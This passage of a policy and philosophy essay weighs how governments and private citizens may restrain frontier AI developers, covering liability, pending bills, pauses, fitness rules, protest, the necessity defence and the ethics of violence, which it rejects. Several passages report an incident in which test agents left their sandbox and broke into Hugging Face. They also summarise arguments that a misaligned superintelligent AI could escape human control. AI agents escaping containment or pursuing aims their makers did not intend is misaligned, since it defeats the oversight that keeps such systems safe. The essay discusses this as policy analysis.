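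Shavell thought injurers escape lawsuits when the harm is spread thinly over many people, takes years to appear or is hard to trace. Harm done by copies of a stolen model might meet all three conditions. After the worst catastrophe, the chance of the company being held liable would be zero. Punitive damages for near misses, or compulsory insurance, would increase what the company expects to pay, but they can't do much if the first serious accident is itself that catastrophe.

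Liability is usually cheaper to run than inspection, because courts cost little until someone gets hurt, while inspectors must be paid even in safe years. But the Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) counts only about five frontier AI companies to inspect, and suggests that the government could test their models faster and more independently than a new market of private assessors could. The US nuclear regulator costs about $1 billion a year, which is about two weeks of OpenAI's revenue.

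Shavell thought that a society should often use both lawsuits and regulation, and that seems right for AI. Lawsuits can handle a chatbot's bad advice to one user reasonably well, but not a catastrophe that no company could pay for. Some legislators want to strengthen both systems. Law360's *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms* reports that on the same day in October 2026, a House Democrat proposed making it easier to sue AI developers and a senior Democratic senator published a plan for regulating catastrophic risks.

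### Do companies have a right to be presumed harmless?

Regulating a risk means restraining people who may never hurt anyone. In *Preventive Justice* (2014), the law professors Andrew Ashworth and Lucia Zedner ask how far a state may coerce people to prevent wrongs they haven't committed. They accept that a state has a duty to protect its citizens, but think people have a right to be presumed harmless, because a person who seems dangerous can still choose not to do wrong. They therefore think a state should use coercion only when it is necessary to prevent serious harm, and restrict people no more than it has to. The state should also have good evidence, let people challenge its decision and review that decision regularly.

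Suppose a state locks up 100 men who each have a 10% chance of committing a serious assault. On average, 90 of them lose their freedom needlessly. If the state instead delays 100 AI models for three months because each has a 10% chance of causing a serious accident, on average 90 of the delays are also needless. Those delays cost developers money, but they don't wrong anyone in the way that needless imprisonment does.

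So a company has a much weaker claim than a person to the presumption of harmlessness. Governments already make drug companies prove that a medicine is safe before selling it, and few people consider this an insult to the companies. The other limits still make sense for companies, mainly because they protect everybody from arbitrary officials. The requirement to use the least restrictive measure is particularly useful, because it rules out a general pause if well-sealed test environments are enough to prevent a disaster, but allows one if nothing less would work.

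In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), Robert Nozick argues that a state may have to compensate the people it restrains. He imagines a man with epilepsy whom the state forbids to drive in case he has a seizure. The man might never have hurt anyone, and not being able to drive is a serious disadvantage in a society built around cars. Nozick thinks the people made safer by the ban should compensate him, for instance by paying for taxis. He thinks they owe nothing to someone they stop from playing Russian roulette on strangers, because that person can live a normal life without it.

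Under Nozick's rule, the government would owe a founder very little compensation, because almost everyone lives a normal life without training a frontier model. It would owe more to a junior engineer who has to leave the country because it closed the project that sponsored his visa. A company would also have a stronger claim if the government stopped only that company and let equally dangerous rivals continue.

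American courts are no more generous. Peter Mugler's brewery in Kansas lost most of its value when the state banned alcohol, and in 1887 the US Supreme Court held that Kansas owed him nothing. A government could still choose to pay AI companies to win their cooperation. But companies that expected payment would have a reason to start dangerous projects so they could be paid to stop.

### What each instrument would stop

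Governments can restrain a developer in several ways, which apply at different stages of a model's development and use. OpenAI's July test is a useful case for evaluating these restraints because it involved a research model that the company never meant to release.

| Instrument | What it can stop | Whom it binds | Effect on the July test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disclosure | Nothing directly | Usually large developers | The test goes ahead |
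| Outside testing | A release, if a bad result has consequences | Developers and their testers | None, unless testers also examine unreleased models |
| Approval before release | A launch | Anyone who wants to offer a powerful model | None |
| Power to block training | A training run and, if the law is broad enough, internal use | Developers with enough computing power | An official who heard about the June alarm could have halted the test |
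| General pause | All work above some limit | Every developer the law can reach | Illegal, if the pause covers existing research models |
| Fitness rules | An unsuitable person taking charge | Named executives | The test goes ahead, but an executive has to answer for it |

California, New York and Illinois have passed disclosure laws, which centre on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reports, according to the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026). California nearly went further in 2024, when its legislature passed SB 1047, which would have banned the release of models that posed an unreasonable risk of catastrophe. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it, although he wrote that "we cannot afford to wait for a major catastrophe to occur" before acting. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) found that later state bills focused more on transparency and less on liability.

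Disclosure is more useful than it looks in the table because it helps other people act. California's lawsuit against OpenAI relies partly on the company's public assurances about its tests, and a company that has published detailed safety rules is easier to sue if it breaks them. But disclosure only helps if someone reads it and has the power to respond. A company can comply with a pure disclosure law by truthfully announcing a reckless plan.

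Outside testing is spreading even without a statute. A White House body called the SI Force has given frontier developers until 31 December 2026 to hire external safety auditors. A law that requires companies to test dangerous abilities must also require them to secure the test environment, because the Hugging Face attack began in the kind of test regulators would want.

The best precedent for requiring approval before release comes from medicine. In 1960 Frances Kelsey, an official at the US Food and Drug Administration, refused to approve thalidomide, a sedative that caused severe birth defects in thousands of babies, mostly in other countries. Requiring approval worked because a pill can't hurt anyone while it sits in a warehouse, but an AI agent can do damage during testing, before its release.

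### Three bills in Congress

*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares three federal bills that were under consideration in early December. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department to evaluate advanced AI, let the government block dangerous models, and leave stronger state laws in place.

The FRONTIER Act is the oldest and the least prescriptive. Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced it in July, and Trahan has since revised it. The July text (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, 2026) defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute, in "a single incident", to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people or to more than $1 billion in property damage. If a chatbot contributed to 60 suicides in 60 different homes, the deaths wouldn't count as a catastrophe under this definition because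 they wouldn't be a single incident.

Readers disagreed about how much the July text would restrain developers. The Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, praised it, citing the government's power to suspend a model's development or deployment. Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, objected that the bill left the decision to release a dangerous model with the developer. Both can be right, because a developer could release a model and the government could suspend it afterwards. But suspension may come too late if people can download the model. The advocacy group also complained that the bill would override state laws immediately, though the private auditors meant to replace them would take years to set up. The revised bill no longer overrides stronger state laws, but it still contains no binding federal safety standards.

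Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require developers to get a licence before releasing an advanced model. Hashim and colleagues think this would in effect put the Trump administration's current practice into law. OpenAI openly supported licensing for powerful models in 2023, according to CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*.

The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft from Representatives Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy, goes furthest of the three bills and is the only one with a Republican sponsor. It would place government evaluators inside AI companies to test models before internal use and before release, whereas the other two bills would have independent organisations do the testing. SAFE would also make developers liable for unintended actions their models take against outsiders, which would help a company in Hugging Face's position.

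SAFE is also the first of these bills to deal directly with AI systems that help build their successors. It would let the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the government's AI testing body, require a company to accept "bounds on the rate of growth in capabilities" and keep a specified level of human oversight. Hashim and colleagues conclude that CAISI could in effect forbid fully automated AI research.

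They think the bill's biggest problem is time. The Commerce Secretary could issue emergency orders to halt a model almost immediately, but most of the other measures would start only after 18 months. If Congress passed the bill in March 2027, those measures would start in September 2028. A new Congress meets in January 2027, and any bill that hasn't passed by then would have to be reintroduced.

A strong rule can also fail if the agency enforcing it has too few staff. The Institute for Security and Technology points out that a release gate constrains developers only to the extent that CAISI can keep up with every frontier release. If its evaluators fall behind, they could delay safe models or approve models they haven't properly examined.

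### A slowdown, a pause or a ban

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published in November 2026, Dario Amodei asked for laws that resemble SAFE in several ways. He wants compulsory risk assessments, outside testing, evaluators inside the companies and a government power to block risky training. He opposes a general pause but proposes waiting perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one, so that people can first look for faults it might pass on.

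*Pacing the Frontier*, an open letter from July 2026, is more cautious about timing. It asks the US government to support an international effort to develop the technical and political tools needed to "deliberately pace" automated AI development, but it doesn't say when anyone should start slowing down. The Office of Rep. Whitesides counts more than 1,300 signers from leading AI companies, including chief executives, co-founders and chief scientists. Whitesides's own response, the Self-Improving AI Monitoring Act, would only have CAISI track how far AI systems can research and build new models by themselves.

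Other people want to stop superintelligence altogether. In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a campaign group, published a statement calling for a ban until scientists broadly agree that it can be built safely and the public strongly supports it. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute made the fullest case in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). Their argument runs roughly like this:

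1. Developers train a model by adjusting billions of numbers until it performs well. They can't choose or read the aims it ends up with.
2. Those aims will probably differ from what the developers wanted.
3. A superintelligent system with such aims would use the world's resources for its own ends, and people couldn't stop it.
4. Engineers normally learn from failures, but the first failure of this kind would kill everyone.

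If all four steps are right, approval and testing are inadequate, because no test of a weaker system shows how a superintelligent one would behave when it could win. Critics mostly doubt the second and fourth steps. They argue that training may produce aims close enough to what developers wanted, and that people may learn how to build stronger systems from the failures of weaker ones. The July break-in supports both sides a little. The agents pursued something their makers hadn't intended, but they did it clumsily enough to get caught, and people learned from it.

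A ban also needs a limit that inspectors can check, and nobody can tell whether a half-trained model will become superintelligent. Yudkowsky and Soares would limit computing power, and suggest international monitoring of anyone with more than about eight of the best AI chips of 2024. But more efficient methods weaken any such limit. Suppose researchers cut the computing power needed for a given ability by two-thirds every year. After three years, a project could do with one chip what used to take 27. The authorities would have to keep lowering the limit or restrict the research, which would mean policing what scientists publish.

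A pause is easier to define if it covers only the largest training runs at a few known companies. Such a pause would also leave existing models in use, so people could keep many of the benefits. But it is hard to decide when to end it. If no conditions are stated, the pause might last long after the danger has passed. A fixed end date might arrive before anybody has used the time to make the next system safer.

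### Who is fit to run an AI company?

All of these measures restrain projects. A government could also control who runs them, as Britain does in banking. British regulators must approve people before they take the most senior jobs at a bank, based on their honesty, reputation, competence and finances. The bank must then check every year that they are still fit for the job. Anyone who wants to buy 10% or more of a bank also needs approval, so an unsuitable owner can't simply appoint a respectable manager and tell them what to do.

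That rule about owners would matter for AI companies, where a founder can keep control after giving up a title. A fitness review could also consider evidence that a trial would probably exclude, such as Florida's stories about Sam Altman's earlier companies. No court has ruled on Florida's allegations, but a regulator could investigate all of them, because a pattern of dishonesty is relevant to whether someone should hold the job.

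Regulators should judge founders by how they have behaved rather than by how dangerous they think AI is. Relevant evidence includes whether they told their boards the truth, kept their safety promises and made sure that warnings reached someone with the power to act. If believing in a 10% chance of catastrophe made an executive unfit, candidates would claim to believe in a much smaller one.

Ashworth and Zedner's limits apply more strongly to bans on executives than to restraints on companies, because a ban ends a particular person's career. The executive should get a hearing, published reasons and an appeal, all of which take time. In 2019 Barclays sent a letter about the relationship between its chief executive, Jes Staley, and Jeffrey Epstein. Staley left the bank in 2021. In 2023 Britain's financial regulator decided to ban him from senior roles, finding that the letter was misleading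 and that he had recklessly approved it. A tribunal upheld the ban only in 2025. Fitness rules are therefore a poor way to stop an imminent danger. An honest replacement might also run the same risky tests, because he would face the same competitors.

### Would the companies write the rules?

The economist George Stigler argued in 1971 that industries often obtain regulation and shape it for their own benefit. According to Axios' *AI leaders beg* (December 2026), David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called Amodei's November plan "regulatory capture". The suspicion is reasonable, because strict rules could leave a few rich companies in control of the industry they say is dangerous. If compliance cost $50 million a year, OpenAI could cover it with a day's revenue, but a start-up that takes in $100 million a year would have to spend half its revenue.

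Legislators can reduce this danger by exempting small developers, as California's SB 53 does for its strictest duties. Companies that ask for weak rules are harder to deal with. In October *Politico* published a draft federal bill that Anthropic had been circulating to lawmakers. In *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, Hashim (2026) called the bill much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and wrote that it would arguably make a dangerous release harder to stop than it already was. Amodei asks for more in his November essay, so the company may have changed its position, but a bill's wording is better evidence than an essay of what a company will accept.

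Who does the testing also matters. The US aviation regulator let Boeing's own employees do much of the work of certifying the 737 MAX before its two fatal crashes. Private auditors who depend on AI companies for their income could become just as lenient. Andrew Freedman, whose organisation Fathom promotes independent verification, wants verifiers to be accountable for real-world outcomes, according to Capitol Releases. Such accountability would help if verifiers risked losing money or their licence when a model they approved caused harm. Government evaluators have less to gain from a favourable report, though after a year inside a company they may start to think like its staff or hope for a job there. Rotating them between companies would reduce that risk.

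Companies also object to following many different sets of rules. In *The Good, the Bad, and the Uncertain*, a post for the libertarian Cato Institute, Londono (2026) argues that a federal law could benefit consumers and industry only if it replaced state laws, because a patchwork of state laws is costly and self-defeating. A company OpenAI's size can afford the extra paperwork, but it can't obey two state laws that conflict. Congress could settle such conflicts without cancelling every stronger state rule. If it cancelled them all and the federal regulator turned out to be weak, people would be left with only the federal minimum.

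### Lost benefits and foreign rivals

Regulators tend to be too cautious because people blame them for a drug that kills, but rarely for a cure that arrives late. In 1973 the economist Sam Peltzman estimated that stricter American drug rules, passed in 1962 after the thalidomide scandal, had cut the number of new drugs by more than half. An AI regulator would have the same incentives and might delay much larger benefits.

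In the worst case, Amodei's 90-day wait would delay by 90 days an AI that would end all deaths from disease, ageing and other causes. At Bostrom's figure of 170,000 deaths a day, 15.3 million people would die in that time. Counting only people alive today, the wait would still be worthwhile if it cut the chance of extinction by about 0.2 percentage points (15.3 million ÷ 8 billion). Four such waits would need to cut it by nearly 0.8 points. The real death toll would probably be far lower, because doctors and scientists could use the new model during the wait, and only its work on a successor would stop. A decades-long ban would be much harder to justify this way.

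Foreign competition is a stronger objection to a long pause than to a short one. If an American developer is six months ahead of a rival that follows no rules, it can make two 90-day delays before the rival catches up. Slowing the leader also slows its followers a little, since they learn from its published research and its models. But a unilateral pause of several years would give up the lead, and the next dangerous system might come from a country where American evaluators can't inspect it.

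International agreement is the only full answer to this, and agreements depend on what each side can check. In 1963 the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union banned nuclear tests in the air, in space and under water, but not underground, because they couldn't agree on inspections. Large data centres are fairly easy to find, and only a few companies make the best chips, but small experiments and new ideas are much easier to hide. Chips can also go missing. Hashim and colleagues report that in early December members of Congress questioned Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, about chips allegedly diverted to China through a company called Megaspeed, and he said he hadn't known. These difficulties are a good reason to develop ways of checking before anyone needs them, as the employees asked in their letter.

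### A government with too much power

A government that can block AI training can also decide who gets the most powerful AI systems. Officials might threaten to delay a model because they dislike its political answers, or halt private work while a secret military programme continues. People who worry about a few founders deciding for everyone should be nearly as worried about one president doing so.

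But governments already have some of this power. The Office of Rep. Lieu, promoting the AI Kill Switch Act, says the Commerce Department "had to awkwardly use an export law" to shut down two Anthropic models with advanced hacking abilities. If so, defeating every AI bill would leave officials improvising with laws written for other purposes. A good statute could limit them by stating the grounds for a halt, ending each order after a fixed time, allowing a quick appeal to a judge and applying the same rules to government projects. *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), from the Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, promises due process and says the emergency power is limited to a "serious and immediate danger". No wording can entirely remove the risk that a determined government would abuse that power, and courts often defer to officials who cite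 national security.

### Acting on uncertain forecasts

In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that AI will change society gradually, as earlier technologies did. They worry that drastic restrictions meant to prevent a speculative disaster would concentrate the technology in a few hands and leave everybody else less able to cope. They would rather make society more resilient, for example by improving computer security. The July break-in makes loss of control look less speculative than it did when they wrote. But better security, which they recommend, would have protected Hugging Face, so the incident doesn't simply refute them.

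Like a judge who issues a narrow order, legislators can partly avoid the argument about forecasts by tying restraint to specific events. For example, a law could require every developer to stop a test when agents leave their sandbox, and allow it to resume once outside evaluators have confirmed the repair. That law would have stopped OpenAI's run on 27 June, and it meets Ashworth and Zedner's demand for evidence because the agents' escape is itself evidence of danger.

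A rule that takes effect only after warning signs appear can't protect anyone from a danger that gives no warning, which is the kind Yudkowsky and Soares fear most. A legislature that takes them seriously has to set limits before any warning appears, such as SAFE's bounds on how fast capabilities may grow, and accept that some will turn out to have been unnecessary.

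## May private people act against developers?

Some people who expect a catastrophe have tried to act themselves instead of waiting for Congress or the courts. Their methods range from resigning to an alleged firebomb attack on Sam Altman's home in April 2026. Resigning needs hardly any justification. The more an action harms other people or interferes with their rights, the more justification it needs, so an attack needs a great deal.

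### Resigning and blowing the whistle

In *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970), the economist Albert Hirschman observed that people who are unhappy with an organisation can leave it or complain. Nobody owes an AI company their labour, so anyone may leave. But someone who leaves quietly can no longer object from inside, and the company may replace them. Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic in September 2026 drew attention because he said publicly why he was leaving.

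OpenAI used to make it expensive for former employees to criticise the company. Daniel Kokotajlo left in April 2024 because he had lost confidence that OpenAI would behave responsibly with very powerful AI. He refused to sign an exit agreement that would have barred him from criticising the company, although he expected to lose shares worth about 85% of his family's wealth. After a journalist revealed the terms the next month, OpenAI said it would not enforce them.

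A whistleblower goes further than someone who resigns, by revealing something the employer wants to keep private. The philosopher Richard De George thought employees may do this if the company threatens the public with serious harm and they have already reported the threat to their manager and everyone else inside the company who might act. He thought they have a duty to do it only if they also have evidence that would convince an impartial outsider and good reason to believe that going public will prevent the harm. Meeting these conditions may take too long in an AI company. OpenAI's alarm of 27 June came only two weeks before the break-in at Hugging Face.

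California's SB 53 bars large developers from punishing employees who report a catastrophic danger to the authorities, but it protects only those whose job involves assessing or managing such risks. An engineer on another team who came across the agents' message board might have to rely on California's general whistleblower law. That law mostly covers reports of lawbreaking, so it might not protect someone who reports a test that is very dangerous but legal.

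### Boycotts and lawful protest

Customers can boycott a developer. In 1982 the US Supreme Court held that the Constitution protects peaceful political boycotts, in a case about Black residents of Claiborne County, Mississippi, who had refused to shop at white-owned stores. But a boycott of an AI company would need to be very large to have much effect. If a million people cancelled subscriptions that cost $20 a month, OpenAI would lose $20 million a month, or 1% of its revenue. Many of them would probably move to a rival, which might reward a more careful company but wouldn't slow the industry much.

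Protesters have also found it hard to get the companies' attention. Gazetteer SF's *A Stop AI activist is standing trial after blockading OpenAI HQ* (2026) describes Guido Reichstadter's hunger strike outside Anthropic's headquarters. He wanted Dario Amodei to meet him, acknowledge the risk of extinction and call for an end to the technology's development. He received no reply and stopped after 30 days, saying his body was beginning to shut down. A hunger strike puts moral pressure on its target while harming only the striker, but an executive who gave in to one would have to consider that the next striker might demand the opposite.

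### Chaining OpenAI's doors

Reichstadter belongs to Stop AI, a small group from the San Francisco Bay Area that wants companies to stop trying to build AI at least as capable as humans. Its members say they blocked OpenAI's doors several times between October 2024 and February 2025.

On 22 February 2025, protesters chained and padlocked the front door of OpenAI's offices and sat down in front of it. According to the San Francisco District Attorney's *Jury Convicts Woman of Trespassing and Interfering with Business*, police told them they could continue protesting if they moved a few feet to the public sidewalk. When they refused, officers cited them and cut the chain. In 2026 a jury convicted one of them, Wynd Kaufmyn, of trespass, interfering with a business, unlawful assembly and refusing to disperse.

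Kaufmyn, a 69-year-old retired teacher, faced up to a year in jail. The judge gave her 14 days, and she expected to serve about seven. IBTimes UK's *Regain Your Humanity* (2026) reports that she began her sentence on 14 August and is believed to be the first person jailed for protesting against AI. *AI Safety Protester Jailed* (Khan, 2026) reports that police in Washington arrested 13 student activists who had occupied a building that houses an OpenAI lobbying office.

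The best-known account of civil disobedience is in John Rawls's *A Theory of Justice* (1971), which defines it as a public, nonviolent and conscientious breach of the law that usually aims to change a law or policy. People who practise it accept arrest, which shows that they respect the legal system as a whole. Rawls thought it was justified mainly against serious and clear injustice, after ordinary appeals have failed.

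The blockade fits the definition well, because the protesters acted openly and Kaufmyn said she was willing to accept the consequences. It fits the justification less well, because people disagree about whether frontier AI is a clear injustice, and ordinary politics had hardly begun to address AI in February 2025. But a few people sitting in a doorway on a Saturday do little damage, so they don't need an especially strong justification. The chain is harder to defend because anyone inside might have needed that door in a fire.

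### Pleading necessity

Kaufmyn's lawyer planned to use the necessity defence, which excuses someone who breaks the law to prevent a greater harm, such as a driver who speeds to get a dying passenger to hospital. KQED's *OpenAI Critic Arrested for SF Protest Ahead of Activist Group's Criminal Trial* quotes a Stop AI statement claiming a "right of necessity" to take nonviolent action against "an imminent threat to our lives".

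California's courts require evidence of six things. A state appeals court listed them in April 2026 in the case of Wayne Hsiung, an animal rights activist who had organised mass trespasses at poultry farms (animallaw.info, *The PEOPLE, Plaintiff and Respondent, v. Wayne Hansen HSIUNG, Defendant and Appellant*, 2026).

| The defendant broke the law... | The blockade of OpenAI |
|---|---|
| to prevent a significant evil | Human extinction qualifies, if the danger is real |
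| with no adequate alternative | The protesters could have stood on the sidewalk, lobbied or sued |
| without creating a greater danger | Probably met, though a chained door is a fire hazard |
| believing in good faith that it was necessary | Probably met |
| when that belief was objectively reasonable | Many experts fear AI, but few would think a padlock could prevent a catastrophe |
| without having substantially contributed to the emergency | Met |

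The harm must also be imminent. Hsiung's group had hired a vet, consulted lawyers and trained volunteers before entering the farms, and the court thought people don't prepare this way for an emergency. That reasoning is a serious problem for any planned protest. A lawyer for an animal rights group argued that cruelty is still an emergency when it goes on for years and the police refuse to act (Roemer 2026, *Can you trespass to save a chicken?*). Stop AI could say something similar about a race between AI companies. But the farm activists removed some hens from the danger they feared, whereas the blockade did not change OpenAI's models.

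The Hsiung court also relied on a 1985 case about protesters who trespassed at a factory that made nuclear missiles. They too feared a catastrophe that could kill huge numbers of people, and they lost because they hadn't shown that they lacked an adequate legal alternative. The judge in that case accepted that people may later see some illegal protests as necessary, but wrote that protesters must be "prepared to bear the short-term consequences of their actions".

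Kaufmyn's lawyer subpoenaed Altman to testify about the dangers of AI, but a judge cancelled the subpoena in December 2025. Altman's testimony might have helped to show that the danger was serious and the fear of it reasonable, but it could hardly have shown that the protesters had no alternative. An Israeli report, ynet's *הראשונה בעולם* (2026), says the jury wasn't persuaded that fear of AI justified breaking the law. It is unclear whether the judge let the jurors consider necessity as a formal defence.

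Hsiung won on a different point, which could help future protesters. The court held that when a crime requires specific intent, the jury should hear evidence that the defendant honestly but wrongly believed necessity made his conduct legal. It overturned two of his three convictions on that ground, including one for trespass with intent to interfere with a business. Kaufmyn was also convicted of that offence.

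Both sides have asked California's Supreme Court to review the ruling. The state's lawyers complain that "a belief in necessity is now a defense", which would let people escape conviction by following their own moral code. That overstates the ruling, which covers only crimes of specific intent, and the court upheld Hsiung's conviction for refusing to leave. Someone who goes to a protest expecting jail will also struggle to convince a jury that she thought her actions were legal.

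### The attack on Sam Altman's home

Prosecutors allege that in April 2026 Daniel Moreno-Gama, a 20-year-old Texan, threw a firebomb over a fence at Altman's San Francisco home. They say he also threatened to burn down OpenAI's headquarters and kill everyone inside, and that he had written against AI companies. Nobody was hurt. Stop AI, the Future of Life Institute and PauseAI, which campaigns for an international halt to the development of the most powerful AI, condemned the attack.

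Moreno-Gama faces state and federal charges, including attempted murder, to which he has pleaded not guilty. In Bloomberg Government's *Sam Altman Attacker Had Mental Health Crisis, Defense Says* (2026), his public defender calls the case "a property crime at best". Attempted murder requires intent to kill, and the alleged threats at the headquarters could be important evidence of it. His lawyer says he was suffering from acute psychosis, which the defence could use to dispute that intent.

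ABC7 San Francisco's *Man accused of throwing Molotov cocktail at OpenAI CEO's SF home* (2026) reports that the accused man's diagnosis could qualify him for a programme that offers treatment instead of prosecution, but that his lawyers weren't seeking this in July. By then the judge had set a preliminary hearing for 19 August to test whether there is enough evidence for a trial. No court is known to have decided whether he is guilty.

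If the defence is right about his illness, the attack is poor evidence of what people who fear AI generally think. But a mentally healthy person could still argue for violence, and that argument needs an answer.

### When may you harm someone to stop a threat?

Most people think you may injure a man who is trying to stab you. Philosophers explain this by saying that he is liable to defensive harm, meaning that he has lost his usual right not to be harmed, so you don't wrong him by fighting back. Helen Frowe and Jonathan Parry survey the theories in the *Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy* article *Self-Defense* (2021). Defensive force normally must also be necessary, meaning that no less harmful method would work about as well, and proportionate to the harm it prevents. Many philosophers add that it must have a reasonable prospect of success, though some treat this as part of necessity.

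Philosophers disagree about what makes a person liable. Judith Thomson thought a person is liable if he would violate your right not to be killed unless stopped, even if he is blameless. Others think he must be at fault. In his influential *Killing in War* (2009), Jeff McMahan takes a position between these, that a person is liable if he is morally responsible for a threat of wrongful harm, even if he isn't to blame for it.

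McMahan describes a careful driver whose well-maintained car goes out of control in a freak accident and heads for a pedestrian. The driver is not to blame, but chose to drive knowing that cars occasionally kill people, whereas the pedestrian didn't choose to do anything dangerous. If only one of them can live, McMahan thinks it is fairer that the driver die, and that the pedestrian may therefore use lethal force.

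By that reasoning, founders would seem liable too, since they know far more about the danger they create than the driver does. But McMahan also distinguishes liability from desert. Someone can deserve punishment even if it would do no good, but they are liable to defensive harm only if harming them would help to prevent the threat.

Imagine that the bakery's van is rolling downhill towards a child while the mechanic who never checked its brakes is at home eating dinner. He is responsible for the danger and deserves blame, but hurting him wouldn't slow the van, so on McMahan's view he isn't liable to be hurt. Some philosophers would say he is liable, but that hurting him is still wrong because it is unnecessary. On either view, nobody may attack him. A founder can likewise be responsible for a serious risk, and deserve to lose his job or even go to prison after a fair trial, without anyone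 having a right to use violence against him.

Responsibility for a risk also spreads widely. The philosopher Seth Lazar pointed out in 2010 that McMahan's theory faces a dilemma in war. If a small amount of responsibility makes someone liable to be killed, then many civilians are liable, because they pay taxes and vote. If liability requires a lot of responsibility, many soldiers aren't liable either. In the AI industry, a low bar would make legitimate targets of junior engineers, people with pensions invested in technology shares and everyone who pays for a chatbot, which would be absurd.

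### The argument from extreme risk

The argument for violence goes roughly like this:

1. You may use force against someone who is responsible for a wrongful threat to innocent people, if it is necessary and proportionate.
2. Founders of AI companies knowingly threaten everyone on Earth.
3. When 8 billion lives are at stake, almost any harm to a founder is proportionate, even if the chance of catastrophe is small.
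4. So you may use force against founders.

A version of this argument is correct for the man playing Russian roulette on his sleeping neighbour. A bystander may tackle him because she can see the gun, he is about to pull the trigger, tackling him ends the danger, and she has no time to call the police. None of this is true of an AI founder. The argument relies entirely on the size of the catastrophe, but size bears only on whether an act is proportionate, not on whether it would work or is necessary.

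The second step is also much less certain than it looks. Experts disagree about whether advanced AI will cause a catastrophe, and any catastrophe would depend on the later choices of many others, including engineers, rival companies, officials and users, some of whom may prevent it. An attacker would also have to know that the founder they target increases the total risk, and nobody can reliably estimate one founder's effect.

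People still have lawful ways to try to stop developers. States are suing OpenAI, Congress has several bills before it, and four nonprofits have asked a court to freeze frontier development at five companies (Nagle 2026, *Nonprofits Sue Five Frontier AI Companies to Freeze Development*). These efforts may well fail, and someone who expects superintelligence within a year or two could reasonably think they are too slow. But defensive force is justified only if it would prevent the harm better than the alternatives, and violence against developers wouldn't prevent it, while these efforts might.

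Removing one person almost certainly wouldn't work. OpenAI's board dismissed Altman in November 2023, but he was back within five days, after more than 700 of the company's roughly 770 employees threatened to leave. Even if he had stayed away, OpenAI would still have had its models, computers and researchers, and its rivals would have carried on. Ted Kaczynski, the Unabomber, killed three people and injured 23 others with bombs between 1978 and 1995 because he wanted to bring down industrial technology, but he didn't slow it.

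Violence could also make a catastrophe more likely. Companies that fear attacks become more secretive, and officials find it harder to support a cause that voters associate with firebombs. Erica Chenoweth and Maria Stephan's *Why Civil Resistance Works* (2011) compared 323 campaigns between 1900 and 2006 and found that 53% of the mainly nonviolent ones succeeded, against 26% of the violent ones. Those campaigns aimed to overthrow governments or win territory, and violent movements may have chosen harder fights, so the figures are only a rough guide to campaigns about AI. But they don't support the idea that violence works when peaceful methods have disappointed people.

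An attack on a founder would also endanger other people. A fire can kill the founder's family, neighbours and the firefighters who respond. None of them has done anything to lose their rights, so harming them needs a separate justification, and an attack that achieves nothing can't provide one.

### Everyone else who feels certain

A person who decides alone to attack someone has no judge to test the evidence and no opponent to point out mistakes. Suppose 1,000 people each become convinced that they must attack a particular person to save the world, and one of them is right. If all of them may act on their beliefs, 999 attacks will be on people who posed no such threat. Restricting the permission to the person who is right doesn't help, because all 1,000 think they are that person.

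In 2009 Scott Roeder shot and killed George Tiller, a Kansas doctor who performed abortions. Roeder sincerely believed he was saving unborn children, but the judge refused to let the jury consider a necessity defense. Anyone who would excuse an attack on an AI founder because the attacker sincerely thought many lives were at stake would have to explain why Roeder was different. Saying that the attacker's belief was true would be a weak explanation, since Roeder would have said the same about his own.

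The same reasoning could also justify violence against people who campaign for safer AI. Someone who believes that superintelligence would end disease and ageing could conclude from Bostrom's figures that activists who win a one-year pause will kill 62 million people. Attacking those activists would be as wrong as attacking developers, and for the same reasons.

### Imminence

Under California's standard jury instructions, someone who kills in self-defence or to defend another person must reasonably believe that death or serious injury is imminent. Belief in future harm isn't enough, "no matter how great or how likely the harm is believed to be". This rules out the argument from extreme risk, which relies on how great a future harm would be.

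Some philosophers think the imminence of an attack matters only as a sign that defensive force is necessary. If a kidnapper tells his prisoner that he will kill her next week, and her only chance to escape is to attack him tonight, it seems cruel to make her wait until he raises the knife. A person who fears AI might say that humanity is in the same position, because by the time a superintelligent system is about to kill everyone, it will be too late to stop it.

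That is a good reason for governments to act early, but it doesn't justify a private attack. The prisoner may act tonight because nobody else can help her and the attack could free her, while opponents of AI can still try to persuade courts, legislatures and other people. The prisoner's case also doesn't undermine the legal rule's practical purpose, which is to limit force to threats that other people can check. They can usually see whether someone is holding a knife, but they can't check a private forecast before the person who made it uses force.

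### What people who expect extinction say about violence

The argument from extreme risk has not persuaded even Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. He has repeatedly opposed violence by individuals, partly because he thinks it can't succeed. In his view only an international agreement that stops every developer would help, and attacks on researchers would make governments less willing to reach one.

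Critics often cite an essay Eliezer Yudkowsky wrote for *Time* in March 2023. He called for a worldwide moratorium on large training runs and wrote that governments should "be willing to destroy a rogue datacenter by airstrike". This is a call for a kind of violence, and a strike on a nuclear-armed country could start a terrible war. But he was describing how states might enforce a treaty whose rules everyone would know in advance, which differs from one person deciding whom to attack. People can reject his treaty while acknowledging that he didn't ask anyone to throw a firebomb.

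The AI researcher David Krueger, who runs the nonprofit Evitable, spoke outside San Francisco's City Hall before Kaufmyn's trial. He said AI companies "have put a gun to all of our heads" and urged people to take direct but nonviolent action.

### Do warnings incite attacks?

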